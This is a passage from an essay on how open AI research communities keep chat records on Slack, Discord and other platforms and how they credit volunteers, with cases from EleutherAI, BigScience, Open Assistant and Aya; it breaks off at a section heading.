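Much of the meaning of chat messages also depends on what everyone in the channel knew that day. One message from Black in EleutherAI's history reads only "yes". A search for the topic won't find it, and a reader who comes across it has to scroll up and guess which of several questions he was answering.

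Members can later edit or delete their messages. Discord marks an edited message as edited but doesn't show other members the earlier wording, and a deleted message leaves no trace. If a member corrects a wrong figure after someone objects to it, the objection then appears to make no sense. On Slack's free plan, a workspace's owners can keep messages for a year without a record of edits and deletions, or keep messages with that record for 90 days. The Linux networking patch was easier to follow because its authors posted each version as a new e-mail and the old ones stayed on the public list.

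Readers may also not notice gaps in the record. LAION's members did part of their research in private threads and on a second server, so a newcomer reading only the public channels might think a project had stalled when it had moved. Messages often link to material stored elsewhere, such as a notebook, a chart or a page of training measurements, which its owner may later remove. Links to files uploaded to Discord expire after about a day if someone pastes them outside the app.

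### Slack's 90 days

These difficulties assume that the message still exists. On Slack's free plan, it may not.

Until September 2022, free Slack workspaces showed their most recent 10,000 messages, however old, so a quiet group could keep several years of discussion. Slack then replaced this with a 90-day limit and said that most of its active free teams would see more of their history. Abbott (2022), in *Why Slack's free plan change is causing an exodus*, calculated that a team would need to send 111 messages a day to benefit. He was writing for Zulip, a rival service, where 93% of active groups on the free plan would have seen less of their history under the same change. Abbott had an obvious interest in criticizing Slack, and Zulip's customers may differ from Slack's, but his arithmetic is right. Small research groups that chat in bursts were likely to lose access to older messages.

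At first Slack only hid older messages in free workspaces, and a group could see them again by paying to upgrade. Since 26 August 2024 it has deleted their messages and files after a year. A group that upgrades now recovers at most another 275 days of history, and Slack says it can't restore anything it has deleted.

If a ten-week research program runs from 1 June to 10 August on a free Slack workspace, messages from the first day disappear from view around 30 August, roughly when the team might start writing a paper. If a reviewer asks in November why the team dropped a dataset in the second week, the discussion will already be hidden. The organisers can still pay to restore it, but Slack may delete it from the following June.

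Longer programs can lose messages before they finish if they use a free Slack workspace. AI Safety Camp's 2026 edition ran from 12 January to 19 April. In a free workspace, its introductions and first plans would have started to disappear around 12 April, a week before the last scheduled meeting and 12 days before the first presentations. The organisers may well have used a paid plan or another platform. Any team can also copy its notes into a document, but beginners are the least likely to know in the first week which messages they will need by the end.

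A commenter on TidBITS's *Slack to Stop Storing Historical Content for Free Workspaces* (2024) described a similar case. The commenter belonged to the xAPI Cohort, a free learning group that ran twice a year for 12 weeks and had used Slack for nearly a decade to form teams, document projects and share code. According to the commenter, the group's sponsor bought a corporate licence to save the archive, then learned that it would have to buy one for each of 5,000 users. The commenter described watching the group's knowledge "erode in a horrible way". Another reader replied that chat was the wrong tool for anything people wanted to keep, and suggested a forum. Nobody else confirmed the commenter's account, but the reply's advice is sound whether or not the account is accurate.

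Moving from a paid plan to the free one also changes who can read what. When a workspace downgrades, Slack deactivates guest accounts, and the owners can readmit those people only as full members with access to the entire workspace. BigScience used guest accounts to limit volunteers to their own groups' channels. A project that did the same and ran out of money would have to let its volunteers into every public channel or lose them.

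### Kubernetes: four days' notice

Large communities with special deals can also face these limits. Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many computers, had a Slack with more than 200,000 users, according to LWN's *Changes to Kubernetes Slack*. Slack had given the project a free, customised enterprise account for a decade. On Monday 16 June 2025, Kubernetes (2025) announced that Slack was ending this arrangement and that the workspace would move to the ordinary free plan that Friday.

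The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, received the same news about its workspace. CNCF (2025) detailed what members would lose. Administrators had backed up every public channel, but members could not search the backup. The administrators were not yet sharing copies of individual channels because they were still considering privacy and security. They could not back up private channels or direct messages, so they asked members to do this within four days using slackdump, an open-source program, and to agree on where to keep the backups. Members would also lose access to files and pinned posts more than 90 days old, so channel owners had to copy anything important to GitHub or Google Docs.

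Then Salesforce, which owns Slack, reversed its decision. Both organisations added a notice that the downgrade would not happen and that nobody needed to hurry, but they didn't explain why. CNCF had been considering a move to Discord but stayed on Slack. It now describes its main workspace as free for projects, with unlimited history, under an agreement between Salesforce and the Linux Foundation. It encourages other projects to move their own workspaces there.

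Even a planned move like that alters the record. The projects add their names to their channels, so "#general" becomes "#project-general", and old references to "#general" now point readers to the wrong place.

Kubernetes lost no messages, and its notice is still easy to find. Short (2025) also sent it to a public mailing list, which anyone can read without an account.

### Hack Club: a bill for $200,000

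Hack Club, a non-profit that teaches teenagers to code, had used Slack for nearly 11 years, first on a free plan for non-profits and later for $5,000 a year. Kalam reported in *Slack is extorting us with a $195k/yr bill increase* that in September 2025 Slack asked it for another $50,000 that week and $200,000 a year from then on. Otherwise, Slack would deactivate the workspace and delete all its messages.

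In a statement on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, Hack Club said Slack had agreed the year before to charge only for staff and volunteers, then changed the terms in the spring to cover every user without sending a new contract. Hack Club added that, as late as 29 August, Slack had told it to ignore the bill.

Neither account includes Slack's side, and one Hacker News reader complained that nobody could judge the price without it. Another estimated from Slack's published rates that a bill this size implied more than 2,000 active members. Hack Club's co-founder put its 2023 budget at about $5 million, so the new fee would have been around 4% of that. An organisation that size might conceivably have paid, but it could hardly have moved 11 years of messages in a week. One of its teenagers alone had sent more than 55,000 messages in about three years.

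Hack Club's staff began moving to Mattermost, a chat program that a group can run on its own machines. Kalam's post spread widely, and Slack's chief executive then offered Hack Club a better plan than its old one. Kalam didn't disclose the terms, but wrote that Hack Club would make owning its data a very big priority from then on.

Most groups can't count on that much attention. The SANS Internet Storm Center has described how the Slack workspace of DShield, a volunteer computer-security project, somehow became an enterprise account. Salesforce repeatedly offered the choice of paying several dollars a month per user or creating a new workspace. Staff who didn't know what had happened gave the organiser conflicting explanations, and the organiser started a new workspace. A 20-person interpretability group with the same problem would probably do the same.

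### New limits on copying messages

In the same months, Slack made it harder for outside programs to copy messages in bulk. A program reads a channel by sending requests to Slack's application programming interface (API), which returns a batch of messages each time. Under Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), new commercially distributed apps that Slack hasn't approved can make only one request a minute and receive up to 15 messages each time. An app that a workspace builds for its own use can still make at least 50 requests a minute and receive up to 1,000 messages each time.

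Reading a million channel messages would take an unapproved commercial app about 46 days, while a community's own app could do it in 20 minutes. Replies in threads need further requests, so both would take longer in practice.

Slack's earlier API terms (2022) forbade developers to exceed its rate limits or build a competing service, but didn't specifically forbid archives. The terms that took effect for new apps on 29 May 2025 are stricter. According to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025), they ban bulk exports, persistent copies, archives and indexes, and the use of the data in large language models. Slack's own summary is vaguer and describes stronger safeguards on how third-party applications store, use and share data. A volunteer can write a bot to publish her community's channels, but would be wise to ask Slack for permission first.

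Slack says it introduced the new rules because an unvetted app could extract large amounts of confidential conversation, including messages from private channels that most employees can't see. This is a real danger for companies, but members of a public research community want strangers to read their discussions. The new rules serve Slack's paying corporate customers rather than these communities.

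Communities can still use Slack's built-in export, but only the two most expensive plans let them export every message, according to Slack's plan comparison. CNCF still recommends slackdump for exporting private channels. Zulip, a Slack competitor, calls the export restrictions "brutal" for communities in *Who owns your Slack history* (2025).

Discord has no built-in way to export a whole server. Members can request a copy of their own data, but it includes only their own messages. Volunteers have written programs that save entire channels, but administrators who use them need to comply with Discord's ban on scraping without consent. EleutherAI's Discord record isn't subject to the 90-day limit on free Slack workspaces, but it is harder to move elsewhere.

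### Better ways to keep a record

An export protects a group from losing its messages, but it doesn't make them easy to read. Slack exports messages as data files, which someone has to load into a viewer or turn into a website before others can search them. CNCF's members would have had a complete backup that none of them could use until someone did this.

The Clojurians Log (2025) publishes messages from the Slack of programmers who use the language Clojure as dated web pages, with each message's author and exact time. When the news about Hack Club broke, somebody pasted its statement into one of the channels. One member doubted that the news affected them, recalling that their own arrangement had "no explicit blessing" and merely continued under agreements with earlier managers. Anyone can now read that exchange without joining the Slack, so such logs work, but the exchange also shows how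 uncertain their future is. The pages can also be hard to follow, as chat often is, because a reader who arrives in the middle has to work out what "that news" was.

Zulip separates conversations by requiring every message in a channel to belong to a named topic, so a reader can open "crash when loading tokenizer" and see only that discussion, even if it lasted three weeks. Administrators can make chosen channels readable on the web without an account. Mathematicians and programmers who use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, hold their main discussions on Zulip and publish an archive. A newcomer stuck on a proof can find an old answer through a search engine and link to it in a paper or a code comment.

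The people writing have extra work, because they must choose a topic for each message or move it later. The larger obstacle is that a new project's likely members are already on Discord. Zulip can import a group's history from Slack, but this doesn't bring the group's members along, although Abbott reported a fortyfold increase in such imports within weeks of the 2022 announcement.

Matrix is an open standard for chat rather than a single company's service. Servers run by different organisations can share a room, and each keeps a copy of the room's messages, so the record can survive if one server closes. A room's administrators can let outsiders read its history. However, someone has to run the servers, and members who delete a message can't be sure that every copy is removed.

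Written digests avoid the technical problems. Apache's rule that members must report the result of a chat to the mailing list produces one, and EleutherAI's blog post on rotary embeddings summarized the tests on its server. Twenty lines that state the question, the result and the settings are more useful to most readers than 2,000 messages. But somebody has to write the digest, usually after the interesting work is over. The writer also decides what to leave out, and usually cuts failed attempts first.

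Marin, a project that trains language models, tries to create a record of its work before the discussion scatters. Linåker and colleagues describe it as an "open lab" that uses the methods of open-source software to make the whole development process visible from the first day. A Marin researcher who wants to try a different mix of training data opens a GitHub issue stating what the experiment is meant to find out. She submits the code as a pull request, others review it, and the results go into the issue whether or not the idea worked. Anyone with the address can read all of this in order.

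An issue describing the intended design next to the code might have helped reviewers catch the oversight in GPT-NeoX-20B, though that code was already public and nobody noticed in time. Marin also has a Discord server, where people presumably have many of their ideas before they open an issue. GitHub also belongs to a company, Microsoft, but every contributor who downloads the code gets its full history, so the most valuable part of the record exists on many computers.

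| Method | What outsiders can read | Who does the work | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack export | Nothing until someone publishes it | A workspace owner | Private channels and direct messages on most plans |
| Bot that publishes a channel | Every message in it | Whoever runs the bot | The context of each message |
| Zulip with public channels | Whole conversations by topic | Everyone, by naming topics | Little, if members keep to the topics |
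| Matrix room with open history | Every message in it | Whoever runs the servers | Separation of topics |
| Written digest | Conclusions and reasons | One willing writer | Most failed attempts |
| Experiments on GitHub | Plan, code and results | The researchers | Ideas that nobody turned into an experiment |

A group with little time should probably begin with digests, because they need no new platform or permission and help readers the most. A group that trains large models has stronger reasons to copy Marin, because each run costs too much to repeat just because someone forgot a setting.

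### The members' side

An archive that helps future readers may harm the people who wrote the messages. People on a chat server ask naive questions, joke, complain about their employers and mention their health. They usually write with only the few dozen people who are active that day in mind, even if the server has 20,000 members.

Researchers have copied such conversations on a large scale. Software engineering researchers published DISCO, about 1.5 million messages from the Discord servers of four programming communities, and had to use a program to separate the overlapping conversations. In 2025 a team at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil released more than two billion messages from 3,167 servers in Discord's directory. The team had replaced users' names with pseudonyms, but many people objected that they had written for their own server and had never agreed to take part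 in a study.

The Brazilian team's downloadable file lets a stranger search thousands of servers at once for one person's words, whereas joining one server to read a discussion takes some effort and leaves the reader among the people who wrote it. This difference weakens the argument that anyone could already join those servers and read the same messages. The other argument for releasing the file is that scholars need data on how people behave online, which otherwise only the company has.

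Pseudonyms in the dataset give limited protection because the original messages are still on Discord. Someone who finds an embarrassing sentence can join the server, search for it and see who wrote it. Better search on the server makes this easier.

In April 2024 Discord banned accounts connected with Spy.pet, a website that sold access to messages scraped from thousands of servers. Discord's terms make no general exception for scholars who scrape messages.

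Once a research server's messages are on the open web, its members should also expect developers to collect them for training language models. EleutherAI's members put Ubuntu's IRC logs in the Pile, a dataset used to train models that anyone can download. Ubuntu publishes its logs openly, so people in its channels had some warning that strangers would read them, but hardly any that models would be trained on them. Deleting a message won't remove it from a model already trained on it.

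Hack Club's message history is the clearest example of a record that its owners should save but not publish. Members needed the 11 years of messages for their projects, but most had been teenagers when they wrote them. AI research servers can also have teenage members.

A research community can avoid much of the conflict by deciding which channels will be public before anyone writes in them. It could publish a few project channels from an announced date, with a notice at the top of each, and keep #off-topic and the beginners' questions visible only to members. Older messages are harder to handle because the people who wrote them had a different understanding of who would read them, and many have since left. The organisers could ask these people for permission before quoting them and summarise the remaining messages without names. This would protect people who would rather forget what they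 wrote, although some contributors would lose credit they want.

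## Who gets credit for work done in a chat channel

Volunteers on an open server are unpaid, so credit may be all they can show outsiders for their work. Phang and colleagues found it hard to keep volunteers committed, and wrote that EleutherAI's continued success depended on finding ways to "encourage, maintain and reward high-quality contributions". The usual forms of credit suit people who write papers or code, but much of the help on a server consists of messages.

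### What the usual forms of credit miss

Medical editors wrote the best-known rules on who counts as an author. Under the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), an author has to:

- contribute substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data;
- draft the paper or revise it critically;
- approve the final version;
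- agree to answer for the work if someone questions it.

People who meet only some of the criteria for authorship belong in the acknowledgements. AI researchers usually follow looser rules, and co-authors often decide among themselves who is listed.

Many journals also ask who did what, using the 14 roles in the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), which include software, investigation, supervision and project administration. CRediT describes contributions but doesn't determine who is an author. Programmers have a third record, the commit history, which lists every change to the code, its date, and the name or username of the person who made it.

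In a hypothetical case, a training run on an open server keeps crashing at the same point. A member known only as saltmarsh reads the error messages and suggests skipping one corrupt batch of data. A developer makes the change and the run recovers, but saltmarsh never posts again.

Under the ICMJE criteria, saltmarsh isn't an author. Even if fixing the crash counts as a substantial contribution, saltmarsh hasn't revised or approved the paper. The committee says people who contribute substantially to the research should have the chance to do both, but the team has no way to reach saltmarsh. The committee also advises authors to get written permission from anyone they thank, so a strict editor might object even to an acknowledgement.

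The CRediT role of investigation fits what saltmarsh did, but somebody first has to list saltmarsh as a contributor. The commit history shows only the developer who typed in the fix, unless the developer adds a line about where it came from. Linux programmers do this with "Reported-by" and "Suggested-by" lines. A developer on GitHub can name a co-author in a commit, but normally needs that person's e-mail address, and nobody has saltmarsh's.

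An early fix may leave even less trace. Black and colleagues described the coding oversight in GPT-NeoX-20B because they noticed it too late to restart the run. If a stranger had spotted it on the first day, the team would have corrected it and had nothing to explain in the paper.

Suggestions are harder to credit than fixes because nobody knows yet whether they are any good. In a message from around early 2022, a member called AI_WAIFU proposed a way for an agent to choose between actions when some possible worlds have an infinite amount at stake, which breaks the ordinary calculation. The agent would score each world on its own scale, from the worst outcome it could get there to the best. AI_WAIFU wrote, "I haven't proved it". A mathematician who proved that the method works would have a strong claim to authorship of the proof, but AI_WAIFU would still deserve credit for the idea. This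 suggestion can at least be traced to AI_WAIFU, because EleutherAI reprinted the message in its second retrospective.

A volunteer who spends a weekend finding out that a method fails may save five other people from repeating the work. But such results seldom appear in a paper, and programmers rarely add the abandoned code to the main project, so the volunteer's name usually appears in neither.

Moderators and people who answer newcomers' questions get the least credit under all three systems. CRediT's supervision role includes mentoring people outside the core team, so an author could claim it for helping beginners. But a moderator who only deletes spam and calms arguments has no paper on which to claim a role. Ding and colleagues call this "glue work" and consider it crucial in volunteer communities. The communities they studied treated programme and community management as forms of leadership,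 and gave official titles to some of the people who did this work.

### How the Pile and GPT-NeoX-20B divided the credit

A paper's *contribution statement* explains which author did what. In their statement for the Pile, Gao and colleagues wrote that all 12 authors had helped design the project and write the paper, which covers much of what the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asks of authors. They then listed each person's tasks, some of them small. Travis Hoppe processed four of the datasets. Noa Nabeshima's only listed task was processing the GitHub data, which Sid Black also did.

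Judging by this statement, a volunteer could become an author by taking charge of one dataset. This is a useful incentive because the job has a clear end and the team can check that it is done. The incentive to help in other ways is weaker. Stella Biderman's entry includes coordinating the project and Jason Phang's includes advising it, but both also did technical work. Three people who reviewed the manuscript were thanked but not named as authors.

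The statement also omits one of the largest contributions, Books3. Shawn Presser supplied it, but his entry mentions only a different collection, BookCorpus2. Gao and colleagues credited him for Books3 in the reference list by citing his tweet announcing it.

Black and colleagues organised the GPT-NeoX-20B contribution statement by task instead of by person, with the tasks grouped under engineering, experiments and broader impacts. Jonathan Tow, for example, worked on evaluations, and Connor Leahy worked on what the model meant for AI alignment. Black was lead developer, and Biderman was lead scientist and project manager. They and Eric Hallahan are the paper's lead authors, and the other 14 authors are listed alphabetically.

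The engineering category "Miscellaneous" lists USVSN Sai Prashanth and Ben Wang. Readers can learn very little from that label about what either of them did, and it understates Wang's contribution. GPT-NeoX-20B has almost the same design as his GPT-J, and the team used his method for setting some of the model's starting weights. Black and colleagues credited these ideas by citing his earlier work.

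How the paper credited technical help is the best guide to what saltmarsh could expect. Black and colleagues thanked Wesley Brown and Eren Doğan for feedback and technical support "throughout the project", but did not make them authors. Brown is apparently the Wes Brown who helped get the cluster's fast network working. Five other people became authors partly or wholly for work on the training infrastructure. The paper gives no rule for separating technical support from work that merits authorship, and Brown may not have wanted to be an author. But if months of support led to an acknowledgement, one message would probably have led to no more than that.

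People who aren't named as authors on a paper can sometimes get credit for its software. In the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, Black and colleagues thanked seven people for their work on LM-Eval-Harness, the toolkit they used to test the model. All seven are among the toolkit's 17 named authors, and other researchers can cite the toolkit separately. The citation for the GPT-NeoX code lists 16 people, seven of whom aren't authors on the paper. Software citations are a good way to recognise programmers, but they don't help someone whose only contribution was a message.

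### Credit in projects with hundreds or thousands of people

The paper on BLOOM, BigScience's language model, has several hundred authors. Le Scao and colleagues grouped them by the kind of work they did, such as preparing data, engineering or evaluation. They listed major contributors separately, defining them as people without whom BLOOM would not have happened or who had spent more than 20% of their time on BigScience. Time is a sensible measure for coordinators, who may have no dataset or experiment to point to. But it is hard to check, and the 20% threshold is harder to meet for a volunteer with a full-time job.

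The list was so broad that joining a working group and completing a modest task was a realistic way to become an author. However, an employer learns little from one name among hundreds without also looking up the category. Saltmarsh would have had to register for BigScience just to read its Slack, and someone would have had to remember the message when the organisers drew up the list.

Companies also publish long contributor lists. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) lists the contributors to two OpenAI models alphabetically. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) separates the core contributors to a family of Google models from the rest. A vague list hurts employees less than it hurts volunteers, because an employee's manager knows what she did and can promote her for it or write her a reference.

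Open Assistant recognised contributors at several levels. Thousands of volunteers contributed to the dataset, but the paper has fewer than 20 authors. Kilcher and colleagues thanked a few other people by name, including Til Jasper Ullrich, who ran tests of the models, and thanked the remaining volunteers as a group for their data, code, moderation, documentation and community organisation. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper lists several people as authors for work like Ullrich's, so the same kind of work can earn an acknowledgement in one project and authorship in another.

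Volunteers could also choose to be named on the project's website. Making this optional protected people who didn't want strangers to know they had taken part. Saltmarsh would have left before making the choice, and so would have been thanked only as part of the group who helped with code.

The website also had daily, weekly, monthly and overall leaderboards, and volunteers rose through levels as they earned points. The organisers gave more points for answering as the assistant than for writing an opening question, because good answers took more effort. They considered letting people with many points choose more interesting tasks. The points rewarded people for doing many tasks, which may have led some to use the automated tools that Kilcher and colleagues suspected, although the paper doesn't link the two.

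Under Aya's first points system, an edit could earn more than a new example. Singh and colleagues gave editors one point for rating an example, one for editing the question and one for editing the answer. Someone who changed a word in each could earn three points in less time than a volunteer needed to write a new example, which earned two. The later Aya Score gave no points for edits like these.

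Volunteers could filter Aya's leaderboard by language, so the top contributor in a language with few speakers online could rank first without competing against hundreds of people working in English. But volunteers earned points only for work on examples. An ambassador who spent an evening recruiting speakers or answering questions on Discord earned none, and saltmarsh would have earned none either.

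Aya's dataset paper has 33 authors, equal to about 1% of the people who registered. Fourteen authors listed the Cohere For AI Community, a volunteer group, as their affiliation, where researchers usually list a university or company.

| Project | What earned a name | What this encouraged | What saltmarsh could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | A specific task, sometimes a small one | Taking charge of a dataset and finishing it | Thanks at most |
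| GPT-NeoX-20B | Work on engineering, experiments or broader impacts | Staying with part of the project | Thanks for technical support at most |
| BLOOM | Work in one of several categories | Joining a working group | A place under engineering, if someone remembered |
| Open Assistant | Building the project, or asking to be on the website's list | Completing many tasks for points | A share in the thanks to all volunteers |
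| Aya | Building the project, or a high place on the leaderboard | At first, making many quick edits | No points |

The Pile's contribution statement is the best model for a small project because it shows what each person did and includes people who did one small task. A project could extend it to chat with little effort by keeping a file of helpful messages, with usernames and dates, and adding each message when it proves useful. The file would preserve details that people are likely to forget within a year, such as who found a corrupt batch.

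### Pseudonyms and references to messages

AI papers already cite people by username. Black and colleagues list nostalgebraist, who devised the logit lens, in their references alongside authors with ordinary surnames. Kilcher and colleagues cite a version of trlX, a training library from CarperAI, whose 29 listed authors include "reciprocated", "cat state" and "crumb", as well as people identified only as "Alan" and "Daniel". The list probably came from the usernames in the project's commit history.

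People can build a reputation under a distinctive username. Anyone who has read several posts by nostalgebraist can use them to judge the next one, without knowing who the author is or where they work. "Daniel" is much less useful, because a stranger can't tell which Daniel wrote the code. Software can also garble real names when it formats a reference. Phang and colleagues' paper lists one author of the GPT-NeoX code as "W. Phil", almost certainly Phil Wang.

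People use pseudonyms for good reasons. A programmer may not want her employer to see what she works on at night, and a student may want to ask basic questions without future employers finding them. But someone who wants to use the credit later has to prove that the account is theirs, which they can do by posting from it if they still have access. If they delete the account, Discord replaces the name on their old messages with a generic label, and anyone who relied on those messages as a record loses their best evidence.

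A reference to a chat message should give the username, server, channel, date and link. Other members can then find the message, but outsiders can't open the link. American Psychological Association style treats sources that readers can't retrieve as personal communications. Authors mention these in the text but leave them out of the reference list, so they don't add to anyone's citation count.

This would be a harsh rule for a public server, because papers cite even private conversations as evidence. Black and colleagues write that the company AI21 trained its Jurassic-1 model on the Pile, and in a footnote they cite "private communication" with the model's makers as confirmation. Readers have to trust them on this, but could check a message on EleutherAI's server by joining, provided nobody had deleted it.

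The safest method is to ask the writer for permission, copy the message into an appendix or a public GitHub issue, and cite the copy. If the writer has gone, as saltmarsh has, the authors could describe the suggestion in their own words and give the username and date. This would credit saltmarsh without republishing a message saltmarsh might want to delete.

### Scooping

*Scooping* means publishing an idea or finding that someone else first shared in a channel, with or without crediting them. Phang and colleagues call it a significant concern. On an open server, a stranger can read a half-finished idea within minutes of joining, without giving a real name. A well-funded laboratory could then take a few days to run an experiment that would take volunteers months of evenings.

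It is hard to prove that someone took an idea from a chat channel. Discord doesn't show who has read a message, so the person who posted the idea can't establish that a rival saw it. The rival may have had the same idea independently, or may have read the message and forgotten where the idea came from. Both are common when many people are reading the same new papers and asking the obvious next question.

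EleutherAI's members tried to protect their findings by publishing them quickly in blog posts and tweets that they could cite later. EleutherAI supplied separate references for its post on rotary embeddings and for Jianlin Su's method, so researchers who used the tests in the post could credit the people who ran them and still credit Su for inventing the method.

A dated post can show later readers who published first, but rivals may still not cite it. It also protects credit only for the people it names. If a lurker suggested one of the tests in the channel and the authors forgot to name them, the post would make the omission harder to correct because later work would cite the post. EleutherAI says some ideas from its alignment discussions reached the Alignment Forum "indirectly". Some of its members also won awards in a contest for ideas on how to elicit the knowledge in models. Forum posts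 and prizes credit named people, even though ten people may have taken part in the original conversation.

Phang and colleagues concluded that scooping was "an acceptable sacrifice" for the benefits of working in public. They don't name any finding that was scooped or any group that scooped one, so nobody can check how often it happened, and the people they had in mind can't respond.

Relations between researchers were friendlier in the better-documented cases of overlapping work. Crowson and colleagues acknowledged Ryan Murdock in the VQGAN-CLIP paper, and Anthropic's researchers cited the Discord group's posts on sparse autoencoders. Meta's use of Bowen Peng's idea from Reddit is less clear, but none of these cases is documented theft from a chat server.

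Being scooped hurts some researchers more than others. EleutherAI as a group can lose one finding and still gain from the people and ideas that its openness attracts. A member who has already published several papers can also absorb the loss. Phang, Gao and Biderman, three of the five people who called the sacrifice acceptable, had already co-written both the Pile and GPT-NeoX-20B papers. For a newcomer, the stolen idea might have led to a first paper. A doctoral student may lose a thesis chapter if another group publishes the main result first.

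However, newcomers also have the most to gain from an open server, because a closed laboratory would probably never have let them in. Experienced members took a risk too, since they posted their own ideas where anyone could read them. The bargain is therefore reasonable if people know about it before they post. EleutherAI had no formal membership, so a newcomer could share an idea without anyone explaining the risk. A notice in each project channel would fix this, and could also suggest that anyone who needs to publish an idea for a degree talk to a supervisor before posting it.

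### What credit is worth to people without credentials

To get a hearing, a self-taught programmer has to show what he has done, while a researcher at a well-known university can get one because of where she works. Ding and colleagues found that the communities they studied gave people from varied backgrounds "a form of accreditation" through membership, official titles (such as "AI Builder" in the Mozilla Festival's group) and their names on papers. Community leaders also thought it important to give volunteers something in return, such as an award or an introduction to someone with other work to offer.

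EleutherAI gives its contributors an affiliation. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025), which describes the openly licensed successor to the Pile, lists 27 authors. Nine gave EleutherAI as an affiliation, and seven of these gave no other. Another author wrote only "Independent". To a reader who knows the field, EleutherAI's name suggests that other researchers have worked with the person and would vouch for them.

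A detailed contribution statement can help an author more than their position in the author list. Anyone considering Hallahan, then an undergraduate, for a job could see that he had worked on the training infrastructure, positional embeddings and the environmental impact assessment. An interviewer could ask about any of these and quickly find out how much he knew.

Companies recruited from the server, but it's hard to tell how much formal credit influenced their hiring. Stability AI, for example, could judge the image researchers it hired by their pictures, their code and what colleagues said about them. Some of those researchers had worked on VQGAN-CLIP long before its paper appeared.

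Brown's career also changed, although he was thanked in the paper rather than listed as an author. After helping with GPT-NeoX-20B, he helped build a commercial service for running such models. He said working with EleutherAI led to "a very interesting career shift" into machine-learning infrastructure. His collaborators had watched him solve problems, so they knew he was good at it without seeing his name on an author list.

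These success stories come from people who stayed in touch with EleutherAI. Nobody has compared them with similar volunteers who weren't credited for their work, so it's unclear how much a name on a paper improves someone's chances. Credit probably matters most to people applying where nobody knows them, especially if their country has few AI employers and they can't travel to conferences. If saltmarsh applied to a company on another continent, a line in the acknowledgements would give the interviewer something to check. Without it, saltmarsh would have to rely on the old message still existing and a developer remembering it.

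## What chat does for distributed research, compared across the cases

Research projects that relied on chat servers differed in much more than how they gave credit. The table lists the main ones.

| Project | Who could join | Who could read the chat | Paid staff | Computing power | Record of decisions | Result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's language models, 2020–22 | Anyone | All members | None | Google, then CoreWeave | Discord and GitHub | Four free models, the largest with 20 billion parameters | Delays, crashes, and leaders who left for jobs |
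| VQGAN-CLIP, 2021–22 | Anyone | All members | None | Free Google accounts and spare GPUs | Shared notebooks | A widely used way of making images | The paper came a year late |
| Sparse autoencoders, 2023 | Anyone | All members | None, but some researchers had grants | CoreWeave, through EleutherAI | Forum posts and GitHub | A conference paper and public code | The first version overlooked earlier research |
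| BigScience, 2021–22 | People whom the organisers admitted | Members of each working group | Hugging Face employees | A French public supercomputer | Shared documents and GitHub | BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters | Groups communicated poorly with one another |
| Open Assistant, 2022–23 | Anyone | All members | Mostly volunteers | Volunteers needed only a browser | Ratings on its website | 161,443 messages in 35 languages | Few moderators for a great deal of text |
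| Aya, 2023 | Anyone | All members | Cohere employees | Volunteers needed only a browser | Ratings on its website | 204,114 examples in 65 languages | Some countries had no access to Discord |
| AI safety programs such as AI Safety Camp | Successful applicants | Participants | Varies | Depends on the project | Final reports and talks | Papers, posts and new researchers | Outsiders seldom hear about failed attempts |

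EleutherAI and BigScience had opposite rules about who could read their discussions, but both needed a sponsor with a large cluster before they could train a big model. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, including EleutherAI, BigScience and Aya, and found that a small group of experts usually did the work during training with a few chosen partners. Many more people took part after the release, when they could adapt or test the model without the original team's help.

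SpeakLeash, a foundation that trains Polish language models, has about 3,500 passive and 100 active members on Discord. Members built tools for collecting data and gave more than 60,000 responses to surveys about toxic language, but the founders made the main decisions about training. One of its developers said that involving 300 people in the training would be "very unoptimized".

BigScience was also more centralised than its rules about consensus suggest. According to Linåker and colleagues, 12 to 45 Hugging Face employees worked on it full-time. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had the final say.

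### Finding people

People who hear about a project can join its server right away. EleutherAI benefited most from this, since several of its later leaders and lead authors arrived as strangers.

A project can recruit widely without an open server. BigScience's organisers sent targeted invitations to 200 or 300 people, then an open invitation that attracted about 1,000. One organiser told Linåker and colleagues about spending a lot of time looking for people beyond existing contacts, for example in South America. Open Assistant and Aya also drew volunteers from outside their servers.

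Recruitment was also much easier for some kinds of work than for others. A developer from EleutherAI said outsiders rarely contribute to the GPT-NeoX training code because few people have the expertise. When someone suggests a project the staff have no time for, the staff sometimes ask that person to lead it. This works well for a small experiment, but the group can't find an expert in training large models just by letting anyone join.

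### Getting answers

The best measurements of how quickly people answer each other in chat come from research on software developers. *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) covers eight communities on Gitter, a chat service whose public rooms anyone can read. One of the communities was for Deeplearning4j, a machine-learning library. The dataset contains 1.4 million messages from 95,416 people, up to November 2020. Shi and colleagues separated 749 overlapping conversations by hand, used these to test four programs for doing the same task, and ran the best program on the remaining messages.

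The first reply took 220 seconds on average, and 80% of first replies came within 343 seconds. But 24% of the conversations in the hand-sorted sample never got a reply.

These figures probably make chat look faster than it is. The slowest first reply in the data took only 21 minutes, although people must sometimes have answered the next morning. The program may have counted those late answers as new conversations. Shi and colleagues also claim that chat replies were 50% faster than fast answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. But they compared Gitter's average with the cutoff for a fast answer on Stack Overflow, rather than with the average fast answer.

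About 29% of the sampled conversations were about how to use a piece of software, and 12% were about errors. Somebody in the room often knows the answer to such questions. Similarly, EleutherAI's programmers helped each other with crashes, and the image-makers gave advice on wording prompts. Research questions are often harder. If someone asks why a model has learned a strange feature, others may have guesses within minutes, but someone still has to run an experiment. Even on Gitter, conversations lasted an hour on average when the first suggestions failed.

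Researchers have also collected developers' messages from Slack and Discord. According to Shi and colleagues, Chatterjee and colleagues found that live chat contains much the same information as Stack Overflow. That finding helps explain what people use chat for, but it doesn't establish whether a research team with a chat server does better work than one without.

### Chance meetings and new ideas

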